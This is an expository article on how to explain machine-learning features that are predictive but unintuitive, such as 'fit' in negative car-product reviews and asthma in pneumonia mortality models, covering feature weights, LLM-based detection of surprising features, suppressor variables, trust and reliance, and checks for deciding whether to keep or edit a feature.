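# Explaining predictive but unintuitive features to people who use AI systems

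## What makes a predictive feature unintuitive

An unintuitive feature is a property of the input that helps a machine-learning model predict correctly on new cases but makes no sense to the person using the model. For example, a model that classifies Amazon reviews as positive or negative learns that the word "problems" is a sign of a positive review and that, for car products, the word "fit" is a sign of a negative one. Most people would guess the reverse. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) reports that both words were among the strongest predictors in its models, and that the models had not learned anything false in either case.

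"Problems" is the easier of the two to explain. Satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems", and a model that treats each word separately doesn't connect "problems" to the negation before it.

The word "fit" predicts negative reviews because buyers mention fit more often when a product doesn't fit. If a wiper blade doesn't fit, it is hard to complain about that without using the word. Buyers whose blades do fit expected them to, so they write about the price or the delivery instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "fit" occurs in 140 of 1,000 negative reviews and in 60 of 1,000 positive ones. Then 70% of the reviews containing the word are negative, even though 60 happy customers used it to say that the product fit. If happy customers mentioned fit as often as unhappy ones, the word would not help predict whether a review was negative, however many wiper blades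 failed to fit.

So the explanation depends on what people choose to say in a review, which differs from what the word means. Qu and colleagues attribute people's confusion to this difference, because models pick up statistical patterns while people understand a review through meaning, usage and experience. People can work out the explanation with some thought. Asked about the word "works", one participant in their study wrote that "people don't tend to be happy if something just works".

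### What a weight shows

A feature is a property of the input that a model uses, such as a word in a review or a patient's diagnosis. In a simple model, each feature has a weight, a number learned in training that sets how strongly and in which direction the feature shifts the prediction. Qu and colleagues used logistic regression, which adds up the weights of the features present and turns the sum *z* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

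Suppose a model uses only three words, with invented weights of +2.0 for "great", +0.7 for "problems" and −1.2 for "fit". A sum of zero means even odds.

| Words in the review | Sum of weights | Probability that the review is positive |
|---|---|---|
| great | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| great, fit | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| problems | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| fit | −1.2 | 0.23 |

Adding "fit" to a review that already contains "great" lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.69. A screen that shows "great" in green and "fit" in red would convey this correctly. This is a feature-importance explanation, which identifies the features that pushed the model towards its output but not why they are predictive. There is nothing more to know about how this small model computes its answer, but the user still doesn't know why "fit" lowers the probability, because the weight of −1.2 contains no information about wiper blades.

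Real models are larger, and their weights are harder to interpret. Each weight reflects what a feature adds after the model accounts for all the others, so two features that overlap heavily can have weights that look wrong when read individually. Qu and colleagues note that researchers in econometrics, psychology and education were reporting unexpected regression coefficients well before anyone spoke of explainable AI.

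Many models have no readable list of weights, but some methods can explain their predictions without inspecting their internals. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which feeds the model many variants of one input and fits a small linear model to the results. The user can then read the linear model's weights, which hold near that input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide the difference between the model's prediction for one input and its average prediction among the features.

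LIME and SHAP give local explanations, which describe a single prediction, such as how "fit" lowered this review's score from 0.88 to 0.69. A global explanation, such as the list of three weights, describes the model's behaviour across all inputs. The choice makes little difference to someone puzzled by "fit", because both kinds show that feature *x* matters for label *y* and the designer of the display has assumed that the user can work out why.

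### Three conditions

Many features look odd for bad reasons. Qu and colleagues limit the problem to features that are predictive for the model, hold on test data, and are unintuitive to a person.

The test-data condition is meant to exclude overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training examples. If a word appears in only six reviews and all six happen to be negative, a model with little data may give it a large weight, and the right response to a puzzled user is that the model is wrong. Qu and colleagues had enough data to make this unlikely. They trained a separate model for each of five product categories on 200,000 reviews and tested each on another 10,000. All five scored at least 0.90 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. For the main part of their user study, they also kept only words whose removal made the model significantly worse.

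This guarantee is limited because the test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews and would share its peculiarities. An artefact, a feature that is predictive only because of how someone collected or sampled the data, can still pass such a test easily. A feature that passes may also fail to predict well in other settings. The word "Chicago" predicts that a review of a Chicago hotel is fake, and a history of asthma was associated with a lower risk of death among pneumonia patients, but a user can't infer from either fact what to expect in Houston or in a different hospital. The three conditions identify which features deserve an explanation, but not whether a model should keep using them.

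Whether a feature is unintuitive, unlike whether it is predictive, depends on who sees it. A clerk who handles returns for a car-parts shop might not find "fit" strange. A feature can also be unintuitive in two ways, and Qu and colleagues included both in their study. "Problems" conflicts with what people expect, while "minutes" is a word few people associate with either positive or negative reviews. "Minutes" predicts positive reviews of car products, where customers write that installation took five minutes, and negative reviews of pet products, where they write that the product broke within minutes. People surprised by "problems" have to revise a belief, but people shown "minutes" don't have one yet and may adopt the first they are given.

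### Unreadable features

Some features confuse people only because of their names. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) presents a taxonomy drawn from work in five fields, including child welfare. There, social workers used a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A linear model computed the score from more than 400 features. Most of the confusion and distrust came from the features rather than from the model or the type of explanation.

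A label such as "x12" or "M_miss_DOB" is unreadable but easy to reword, for example as "Mother is missing date of birth". A readable feature can still be unintuitive. One social worker read, in plain words, that missing birth dates for both parents significantly lowered the predicted risk, and remarked, "I can't imagine [that] is protective." Zytek and colleagues would call this feature understandable but not "meaningful", their word for a feature that users have grounds to connect with the outcome. Rewording will not help here, because the social worker already knows what the feature refers to and wants to know what it has to do with a child's safety.

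One plausible guess is that a thin file means the family has had little contact with the agency. It could equally mean that clerks fill in birth dates only once a case becomes serious, in which case the feature reflects office habits. These possibilities would justify rather different attitudes to the score, but users cannot tell from the feature-importance explanation which is correct.

### Trust and reliance

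Research on how users should treat such a feature distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, the behaviour of following a model's output in one's own decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found researchers still divided over how to measure appropriate reliance. The basic errors are clear enough, though: over-reliance is following the model when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting its output when it is right.

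Trust in a system does not reliably predict whether people will rely on it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) points out that people may say they trust a system and then act as if they did not, so a questionnaire cannot replace a record of their decisions. People may also rely on a system they do not trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the motives for relying on a system. A reviewer with 300 cases to clear by Friday may follow a score despite having little confidence in it.

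More trust is not always an improvement. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, which is the model's capacity to do what the user counts on it to do. Trust is warranted when trustworthiness causes it, so warranted trust would fall if someone damaged the model. A user who trusts a model because of its attractive interface would still trust it after the damage, so that trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent.

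The same test applies to a single feature. If the shop starts asking every customer, "Did the product fit?", satisfied buyers will use the word too. It will soon lose much of its value as a sign of a bad review, and will warrant less trust. A user who knows why "fit" predicted bad reviews, and not only that its weight is −1.2, can anticipate this before the errors appear.

Jacovi and Miller also describe two routes to warranted trust. Intrinsic trust arises when the user understands the model's reasoning and finds that it matches prior ideas of good reasoning. A user who thinks the number of commas should have no bearing on a decision will object to a model that counts commas. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's record, such as its results on a test set that resembles real use. An unintuitive feature rules out the intrinsic route by definition, so the designer can either point to the record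 or explain why the feature is predictive. An explanation changes what the user regards as sensible. For example, a person who understands why satisfied buyers don't mention fit will no longer object to the weight.

### When the reason is wrong

Unfortunately, a false reason can change people's minds in the same way. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. Much of the later work relies on this distinction. They suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation.

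Their definition of "faithful" covers only the model. For unintuitive features it must also cover the data, because a reason makes a claim about the data too. Suppose a designer tells users that "fit" signals a bad review because angry customers write about "throwing a fit". The model does treat "fit" as a sign of a bad review, so the explanation is right about the model but wrong about what customers write. Anyone could discover this error by reading fifty reviews, but not by inspecting the model's weights.

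The danger has grown since language models began to give reasons on request. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, describe models' explanations of their own answers as highly plausible and "questionably faithful", partly because a model produces the explanation by the same process as the answer, with no special access to how it reached that answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide spurious correlations, which users should be looking for when they see a strange feature. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, treat a language model's reasons as conjectures to test against data.

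Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge a language model's answers to eight hard science and mathematics problems, half of which the model had got wrong. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of the correct answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. When they also read an argument for the answer, they accepted 74.0% and 58.0%. The abstract calls such explanations "persuasive but not informative", which overstates these results, since acceptance rose more for correct answers than for wrong ones. With 25 people per condition, each percentage is based on about a hundred judgements, so a rise of four points could easily be chance. Still, the argument did not visibly help participants reject wrong answers, and they accepted more than half of them. The study tested explanations of answers,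 not of features, so its result applies to features only by analogy.

A false reason can do harm even when the prediction is correct. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, had 160 people classify buildings by architectural style, some of them with correct AI advice and an incorrect explanation. The people given incorrect explanations learned faulty strategies from them and did worse when they later classified buildings alone. The "throwing a fit" story could do similar damage. Users who believed it would be right to accept the feature, but they would then search reviews for angry customers instead of parts that are the wrong size.

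Explaining any unintuitive feature is difficult because a reason can help people accept a sound feature they would otherwise have rejected, but it can equally help them accept an unsound one. The social worker who doubted the missing birth dates may have been relying too little on a good predictor or may have caught an artefact. A fluent explanation about thin files would have removed the doubt in either case.

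## Finding the features that people will not expect

People have to notice an unintuitive feature before they can explain it. Most of the large weights in a review classifier need no explanation, since anyone can see why "great" signals a positive review and "terrible" a negative one. A panel of users could look through all the weights for odd words, but that takes a lot of work. Qu and colleagues instead used a language model to estimate what people would expect of each word, then compared that estimate with the word's weight.

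### Comparing the weight with an expectation

For each of their five product categories, they took the 200 words with the highest weights and the 200 with the lowest. They then gave each word to BART, a 2020 language model that can estimate how likely one text is to follow logically from another. The prompt was "In Amazon reviews of [CATEGORY] products, word *w* is *y*", where *y* was either "positive" or "negative". BART gave each option a probability, and the two probabilities summed to 1. A word sounds positive if its probability of "positive" is near 1, negative if it is near 0, and like neither if it is near 0.5.

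The procedure flags a word if the language model's probability conflicts with the word's weight or is inconclusive. The two conflict if the probability is below 0.2 for a word that predicts positive reviews or above 0.8 for a word that predicts negative ones. A probability between 0.2 and 0.8 is inconclusive. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Word | Reviews it predicts | Probability of "positive" | Outcome |
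|---|---|---|---|
| great | positive | 0.98 | no flag |
| problems | positive | 0.06 | flag (conflict) |
| minutes | positive | 0.45 | flag (undecided) |
| fit | negative | 0.90 | flag (conflict) |
| terrible | negative | 0.02 | no flag |

The procedure flags every word unless the language model's prediction clearly matches the direction of the word's weight. It flags a positive predictor with a probability of 0.75, even though that probability points in the right direction, so the list will include some words that puzzle nobody. This may be acceptable, because an unnecessary explanation is a smaller problem for the user than a confusing word left unexplained.

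### Checking the estimates against people

The first phase of Qu and colleagues' 300-person study tested whether BART's probabilities resembled human expectations. They chose 600 words, 120 per category, to cover the range from obvious to odd. The participants were crowdworkers from the US, the UK and Canada who had shopped online and written reviews. Each participant judged ten words, so each word received five judgements. Participants answered the question "Which sentiment is each word more likely to convey?" with "positive", "negative" or "not sure", using only their intuition.

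The human score for a word is a weighted average of the five votes:

human score = (1 × positive votes + 0.5 × "not sure" votes + 0 × negative votes) / 5

Suppose one person votes positive, one is not sure and three vote negative. The score is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 5 = 0.3, so the word counts as undecided under the cut-offs above, even though three of the five people expected it to be negative. A word scores below 0.2 only if at least four people vote negative and none vote positive.

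Across the 600 words, the human scores and BART's probabilities had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. Qu and colleagues suggest that a language model could therefore act as a "surrogate average user" and detect explanations that need further explaining. This is good evidence for words and sentiment, and it came from a language model that was already four years old.

The correlation is weaker evidence for the flags themselves. The sample included easy words by design, and people and language models will nearly always agree on these, which raises the correlation. The doubtful words matter more for the flags, but Qu and colleagues give no separate figure for them. A correlation is also unaffected by any consistent difference in level. If BART gave 0.85 to words that people scored at 0.65, the correlation could still be very high, but BART's scores would indicate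 a clear expectation where people had only a weak one.

The second phase offers a partial check, because some participants judged flagged words without help and got the direction right only half the time. This shows that the flagged words were not obvious, and Qu and colleagues take it as confirmation that they were unintuitive. But if most of the words had reversed people's expectations, as "problems" does, participants who followed their intuition should have been wrong well over half the time. A score of 50% suggests a mixture, in which many words gave people little basis for a guess.

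### Surprises in medical models

A language model can also look for surprises without a list of words to judge. *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues, 2023) tried this on a model that predicted deaths among pneumonia patients. It was a generalised additive model, which has one curve for each feature and adds up their contributions. A reader can therefore see how the predicted risk changes with, for example, heart rate. The researchers turned each curve into a list of value ranges and contributions, and gave the lists one at a time to GPT-4, a leading language model of the time. They told it to pay special attention to anything abnormal, then asked it to rank the surprises.

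GPT-4's list included a drop in predicted risk at heart rates of 170 to 200 beats per minute, and another at high levels of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Its possible explanations for the second drop were that the data contained too few patients with such high levels, or that patients this ill received more aggressive care. GPT-4 also flagged physically impossible negative values on the curve for albumin, a blood protein.

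Some of the output was hard to use. One reported surprise, a rise in risk as albumin increased to about 2.1, could refer to any of three parts of the curve, one of which mostly reflected missing values recorded as zero. More worryingly, the older GPT-3.5 listed five surprises about pneumonia patients, including a lower death rate among smokers, when the researchers had given it no model to examine. GPT-4 replied to the same prompt that it had no graphs to interpret. Still, a language model trained on papers about pneumonia models could repeat the surprises they report instead of finding those in the model it is given.

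Lengerich and colleagues called their results preliminary, and neither they nor a follow-up paper, *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, tested whether the surprises held in new patients. Liu and Yang (2026) ran such a test in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries alone*. They trained eight models to predict the outcomes of stroke patients in a trial, and let GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model from OpenAI, request predictions from them. It had to list every relationship that was not standard medical knowledge or that it would not expect. A typical audit produced 58 relationships. After merging repeated audits of the same model, Liu and Yang had 601 to test on patients who had joined the trial later.

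Only 68 of the relationships held, or 11%, compared with 6% for random pairs of features. The test required a statistically significant effect after adjusting for all the other inputs, so some real but weak relationships will have failed it. GPT-6 Astra had also estimated how likely each relationship was to hold, but its estimates were only slightly better than chance at distinguishing those that held from those that didn't.

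Checking the relationships against the training data first made a large difference. Of the 103 that passed, 33% held in later patients. An ordinary statistical search for strong relationships did about as well after the same check, at 30%. The language model's judgments of what is surprising therefore added little to the search for predictive relationships. Qu and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from the strongest weights of a well-tested model and only then asking which of them people would find odd, which seems the better order.

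GPT-6 Astra did much better at spotting obvious contradictions. Liu and Yang made eight altered copies of their models, each with the effect of a well-established risk factor reversed. GPT-6 Astra found all but the smallest reversal in every audit. But a simple program with a list of ten risk factors and the known direction of each one's effect found all eight.

### Whose expectations

GPT-4 also ranked systolic blood pressure among the surprises in the pneumonia model, because predicted risk fell as pressure rose. The reason it gave was that high blood pressure usually indicates severe health risks, which is roughly what a healthy adult hears at a check-up. But Lengerich and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that the link between extremely low blood pressure and death in hospital is well known. A hospital doctor would probably expect at least part of this curve and would not need it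 explained.

Qu and colleagues compared BART with ordinary shoppers, which is appropriate for a tool for ordinary shoppers, but their result does not carry over to specialists. *Explainable AI in Usable Privacy and Security* (2025) notes that lay users often agree with language models in expert domains, while experts disagree more often. A language model may therefore flag features that experts find obvious and miss features that conflict with something only experts know.

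Failing to identify a feature that people will find strange is probably worse than flagging one that they would have expected. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2023), which includes a field experiment with counsellors at a public employment service, argues that an explanation can draw attention to the feature that conflicts with a person's belief and away from other relevant features. A counsellor who focuses on one strange feature may give too little thought to the rest of the case.

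Experts can also search for unintuitive features themselves. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that shows scores from three feature-importance methods side by side, along with rules extracted from the same model. The expert looks for disagreements between the methods, or between the methods and the expert's own knowledge of the field. This comparison helps because a strange score sometimes comes from the explanation method and not from the model. Three specialists tried the interface and found it useful, although the one with no background in explainable AI had more trouble relating the rules to the scores. A trial with three people can't show how many unintuitive features such a search would miss.

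People within a group also differ, and an average hides this. A human score of 0.5 can mean that all five people were unsure, or that two voted positive, two voted negative and one was unsure. In the second case, two people will be surprised whether the feature's weight is positive or negative. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) describes a study in which users saw feature-importance scores with summaries by a language model. Some users accepted the explanations at face value, and others dismissed them when they conflicted with their own understanding of the data. The designers could not have predicted which users would object from an estimate of the average user.

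### Asking users first

The system could instead ask the person who will use the model, with the same question as in the first phase. A screen would show ten words, and the user would say what each one suggests. The screen would then show the weights and explain those that differ from the user's answers. A returns clerk who already expects "fit" to be negative would get no explanation of it. The user has to answer before seeing the weights, because afterwards people may find it hard to remember what they would have guessed.

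Qu and colleagues came close to this design. At the end of the second phase, participants saw their own judgements of four words next to the model's. But every participant saw this comparison, so the study can't show whether it helped.

Asking a user about ten words takes a minute or two, but few users would answer questions about 400. A designer could use a language model to choose the words that users are likely to find unexpected, and ask the user only about those.

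For experts, writing the expectations down once for a whole profession may be enough. Liu and Yang did this on a small scale with a list of ten risk factors. They took the expected direction of each factor from published research on stroke and fixed the list before running any audits, so nobody could adjust the expectations to suit the results. But such a list covers only what someone thought to include. GPT-6 Astra flagged a feature as pointing the wrong way 156 times, and the program could not check 43 of these cases because the feature was not on the list.

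### Tasks where people have no expectations

Sentiment is an easy case for a language model, because many words sound positive or negative on their own. Hardly anyone has a view on whether "Chicago" or "floor" suggests that a hotel review is fake. In their later study of such reviews, Qu and colleagues kept 30 words that were strong predictors in all ten classifiers they trained on different parts of the data. They wrote that they expected most laypeople to wonder about these words. This is a reasonable assumption, but they did not test it or estimate how unintuitive each word was.

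The flagging procedure would not have helped much here. If a language model imitated people well, it would return a probability near 0.5 for almost every word, and the procedure would flag nearly the whole list. If it imitated them badly, it might return confident answers that no person shares. A designer can't use the correlation of 0.91 to predict which would happen, because it comes from a task where people had expectations for the model to imitate.

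There is some evidence that language models agree with people more on some kinds of judgement than on others. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* compared language models with human ratings of thousands of words and found significantly better agreement on properties such as emotional tone and familiarity than on sensory ones such as taste and smell.

The correlation also covers only single words. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (Martínez, Molero and González, 2025) found that GPT-4o's ratings of how concrete such expressions are correlated at about 0.8 with human ratings. So language models can judge the concreteness of phrases fairly well, but this doesn't show that they can judge what people expect a phrase to predict. Features such as a diagnosis, or a combination of age and blood pressure, differ even more from the words Qu and colleagues tested.

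To use the procedure on such features, a designer would have to repeat the first phase for them. This need not be expensive with lay users. If each feature needs five judgements and each person judges ten features, 100 features would take 50 people, though 50 stroke specialists would be harder to find.

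## Checking why the feature predicts and whether to keep it

A user who distrusts a strange feature may be right, so before explaining the feature, a designer has to find out why it predicts and whether the model should keep using it. The feature may reflect a real regularity, as "fit" does. It may also predict because of the treatment some people received (as in the best-known case), correlation with other features, chance, or the way records were kept.

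### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and safer for them. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.

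The researchers also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor, so the team asked them about the rule. According to a first-person account, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors said the pattern in the data was probably real. Asthma patients who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

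Suppose, using invented numbers, that 11% of patients without asthma die, while 20% of asthma patients would die with ordinary care and 5% with intensive care. The asthma patients in the records all received intensive care, so the model sees only the 5% death rate and classifies them as low-risk. If the hospital then sends asthma patients home, they lose the intensive care that kept their death rate at 5%.

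The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They could have corrected the asthma pattern, for example by removing the feature or retraining without asthma patients, but nobody could interpret the networks well enough to know what else they had learned. The networks might also have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, for instance, if pregnant women received more aggressive treatment too. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern but let them correct it by changing one weight.

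Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a generalised additive model, the type with a readable curve for each feature, on data from 14,199 of the project's patients. Asthma was again associated with a lower risk in the model. So were chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

Some accounts state the intensive-care explanation as fact, while others are more cautious. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, write only that earlier and more intensive care could be the reason. Caruana (2017) also mentions that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If intensive care saved the asthma patients, sending them home would be dangerous. But if they did well because they arrived earlier and less ill, some of the lower risk would remain even at home. An experiment to find out which explanation is right would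 have to withhold care from some asthma patients, which would be unethical.

### Chance and record-keeping

The pneumonia model also predicted a much lower risk for patients over 100 than for patients in their nineties. Very few patients were that old, and Caruana and colleagues suspected mild overfitting. They also acknowledged that people who live so long may be unusually resilient.

Rare features produce many such accidents. Suppose that half of all reviews are positive and that a word unrelated to sentiment appears in six reviews. The probability that all six have the same label is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 32. Among 10,000 such words, about 300 would look like perfect predictors.

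An artefact can involve thousands of cases. In the pneumonia data, a breathing rate of zero predicts a low risk of death, because zero was the code for a missing value. Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients and never as a value between 40 and 120, apparently because staff entered zero whenever the rate was normal. If another hospital entered a healthy patient's true rate of 72, the model would be predicting from a value that never occurred in its training data.

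### When one feature corrects another

Because of correlations between features, a model can give a large weight to a feature that has no relation to the outcome. Suppose the outcome *y* equals a signal *s*, which the model can't observe directly. The feature *x₁* contains the signal plus some noise *n*, and the feature *x₂* contains only the noise. The signal and the noise are independent and average zero:

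*y* = *s*

*x₁* = *s* + *n*

*x₂* = *n*

A linear model predicts *y* as *ax₁* + *bx₂*. Substituting the definitions gives *a*(*s* + *n*) + *bn*, or *as* + (*a* + *b*)*n*. This always equals *s* only if *a* is 1 and *a* + *b* is 0, so *b* is −1. The best model is therefore *x₁* − *x₂*, which makes no errors. It gives *x₂* a weight of −1, although *x₂* is uncorrelated with *y*.

The table shows the four possible cases if *s* and *n* can each be only 1 or −1, with equal probability.

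| *y* = *s* | *x₂* = *n* | *x₁* = *s* + *n* | *x₁* − *x₂* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

Knowing *x₂* alone doesn't help predict *y*, because both values of *x₂* occur equally often with each value of *y*. But when *x₁* is 0, *y* could be either 1 or −1, and *x₂* determines which it is.

Statisticians call a feature like *x₂* a suppressor variable. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) warned brain researchers about such features in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give a medical example. A disease is equally common in men and women and raises a marker in the body, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A model that takes the patient's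 sex as an input can subtract the normal level for that sex, so it gives sex a weight. A clinician who sees the weight may wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex. Another clinician, who knows that it isn't, may wrongly conclude that the model is untrustworthy.

Common explanation methods don't prevent this mistake. Wilming and colleagues generated 64-pixel images in two classes, in which some pixels differed between the classes and others contained only noise. They trained linear classifiers on the images and applied a range of explanation methods. LIME and SHAP both assigned importance to pixels unrelated to the class. So did permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values across examples and measures how much worse the model becomes. Permutation importance also rated one area of pure noise above an area that contained only signal. *Theoretical Behavior of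 XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) proves that many methods fail in this way even with two features, and that some methods avoid it by accounting for the correlation between the features.

Haufe and colleagues proposed correcting linear models by replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the example above, the output is *s*, so *x₁* gets a positive value and *x₂* gets zero. Two brain-imaging studies, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* and *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, apply the correction before interpreting their models.

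The corrected values also leave out the fact that changing *x₂* would still change the prediction. A designer can compare a feature's weight with its simple association with the outcome. For "fit" the two agree, because the weight is negative and most reviews with the word are negative. If they disagree, the explanation has to mention another feature, for example by telling the clinician that the model uses sex to adjust the marker. Wilming and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how much suppressors distort explanations in practice, and that the amount probably differs between fields.

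### What each check can rule out

Accuracy on held-out test data is the usual starting point, but it is weak evidence about any one rare feature. When Wang and colleagues raised the predicted risk of the oldest pneumonia patients to match that of slightly younger ones, accuracy fell by only 0.0004. An error affecting so few patients would be just as hard to detect. Treatment effects can also pass an accuracy check as easily as artefacts. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that learning such patterns even raises a model's score on the test set.

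Next, the designer can remove the feature, retrain the model and compare the accuracy. If accuracy clearly drops, the other features can't replace the one removed, but that doesn't show that the feature itself is related to the outcome. If *s* and *n* vary equally in the example above, removing *x₂* cuts the share of the variation in *y* that the model explains from 100% to 50%, even though *x₂* on its own explains none. If accuracy stays the same, the feature may be useless, or another feature may contain the same information.

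Chance is easier to rule out. One can train the model several times on different parts of the data, called folds, and check whether the feature's weight keeps its sign and approximate size. Caruana and colleagues did something similar with 100 random resamples of their patients. Above age 90, the results varied so much that the true risk could have been constant, which is a good reason to doubt the drop after 100. A weight that keeps changing sign may be due to chance, or to two closely correlated features that divide an effect differently each time. A stable weight can still be misleading. The asthma pattern should appear in every fold because the asthma patients in each one received the same kind of care.

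Data from another place or time can expose artefacts, and Caruana recommends comparing the curves with those from other years. For example, predicted pneumonia risk jumped slightly at age 67. Caruana and colleagues suggested that retirement might have changed patients' activity, insurance and willingness to seek care. If so, the jump should appear at a different age in places where people retire earlier or later. A feature that fails this check may still be valid where it was found, as the word "Chicago" is for hotels in Chicago but not in Houston. A feature can also pass the check everywhere and still be dangerous. If hospitals across the country send asthma patients to intensive care, asthma will predict survival in all of them.

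The remaining check is to ask what would happen if someone acted on the prediction. The asthma feature fails if a low risk score sends patients home, because they would lose the care that made the score low. It passes for an insurer that only wants to predict how many patients will die under existing care. Caruana says the unedited model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. "Fit" passes if a shop uses the classifier to sort reviews that customers have already written. People need to know what causes the outcome to do this check, and they may not think to ask about a feature whose weight looks normal.

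### Keeping, editing or removing the feature

If a feature passes these checks, the designer can keep and explain it. This doesn't reduce accuracy, but the designer has to find a reason that is true of the data and check it again when conditions change. A suppressor needs a longer explanation because its weight makes sense only together with the feature it corrects.

Keeping the feature with a warning suits a model that is right for some uses and wrong for others. The hospital could note beside the pneumonia score that it applies to asthma patients only if they receive intensive care. The doctor would then have to correct the score mentally, without knowing by how much. The warning also disappears if the hospital passes the score to another program that reads only the number.

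Editing the weight removes the problem from the score itself. This is easiest in an additive model, where each feature makes a separate contribution. Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, a tool that lets people reshape each feature's curve on screen and see the effect on accuracy. With a physician, they set the effect of asthma to zero, so the model treats asthma patients as average. They call this edit conservative because asthma patients may actually be at higher risk.

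They also raised the curve for the oldest patients. In a sample of 5,000, this change affected 28 patients and made the model wrongly predict death for two who survived. The tool showed that a disproportionate number of the 28 were women, since women live longer on average. An editor who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this.

The main drawback of editing is that the data can't confirm the new value. Setting the asthma term to zero may make predictions on old records worse, because the asthma patients in those records benefited from intensive care. The editor has to rely on judgement, including about which errors do more harm. In a model of sepsis in children, the predicted risk dipped slightly between 103°F and 104°F. The physician flattened the dip, accepting more false alarms to avoid missing a sick child. Wang and colleagues say they might edit a prostate cancer model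 in the other direction, because false alarms do more harm there.

People also disagree about when to edit. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a model that predicted loan repayment. One thought it more objective to retrain the model until it learned the expected trends. Another worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". But retraining until the result looks right also imposes the designer's expectations, and it leaves less of a record than an edit with a note attached.

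If the feature is removed, its effect can return through correlated features when the model is retrained. Suppose a linear model uses only asthma and wheezing, with a weight of −1.0 for asthma and 0 for wheezing. If 60% of wheezing patients have asthma, compared with 5% of the others, removing asthma and retraining gives wheezing a weight of −1.0 × (0.60 − 0.05), or −0.55. The model now underestimates the risk of wheezing patients, including those without asthma, and it no longer has an asthma feature for reviewers to find.

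Caruana therefore advises designers to keep the problematic feature during training and delete or edit its effect afterwards. The model can then attribute the effect to asthma, where people can see it. The edit may not remove the whole effect, because chronic lung disease also lowers the predicted risk in the pneumonia model. An asthma patient with that diagnosis would still get a lower score after the edit.

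### Whether intuition should decide

Designers sometimes remove a feature because they can't explain it to customers, even if they have no evidence that it is unsound. US lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, and two of the data scientists in the study said they had to remove counterintuitive patterns for this reason. The loan model in the study contained such a pattern: among people with very little debt, those with slightly more debt were more likely to repay. Five of the seven data scientists thought this made sense, because people with no debt often have little experience of repaying loans. Two of the five raised the scores of people with low debt anyway, one of them to avoid punishing people for having no debt.

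In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) ask whether intuition should decide which grounds for a decision are acceptable. They first distinguish inscrutable models from nonintuitive ones. An inscrutable model has rules so numerous, complex and interdependent that people can't follow them. A nonintuitive model may have rules that anyone can follow, but nobody can sensibly explain why they hold. Simplifying a model makes it less inscrutable, but can leave its rules just as nonintuitive.

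They chose the word "nonintuitive" deliberately. They use "unintuitive" for a result that is unexpected but easy to understand once explained, which describes "fit" well. They are more concerned with features that people cannot explain at all. They imagine the pneumonia model relying on skin cancer instead of asthma. Even an expert would be unable to explain this, but it would also be a mistake to dismiss it as an artefact.

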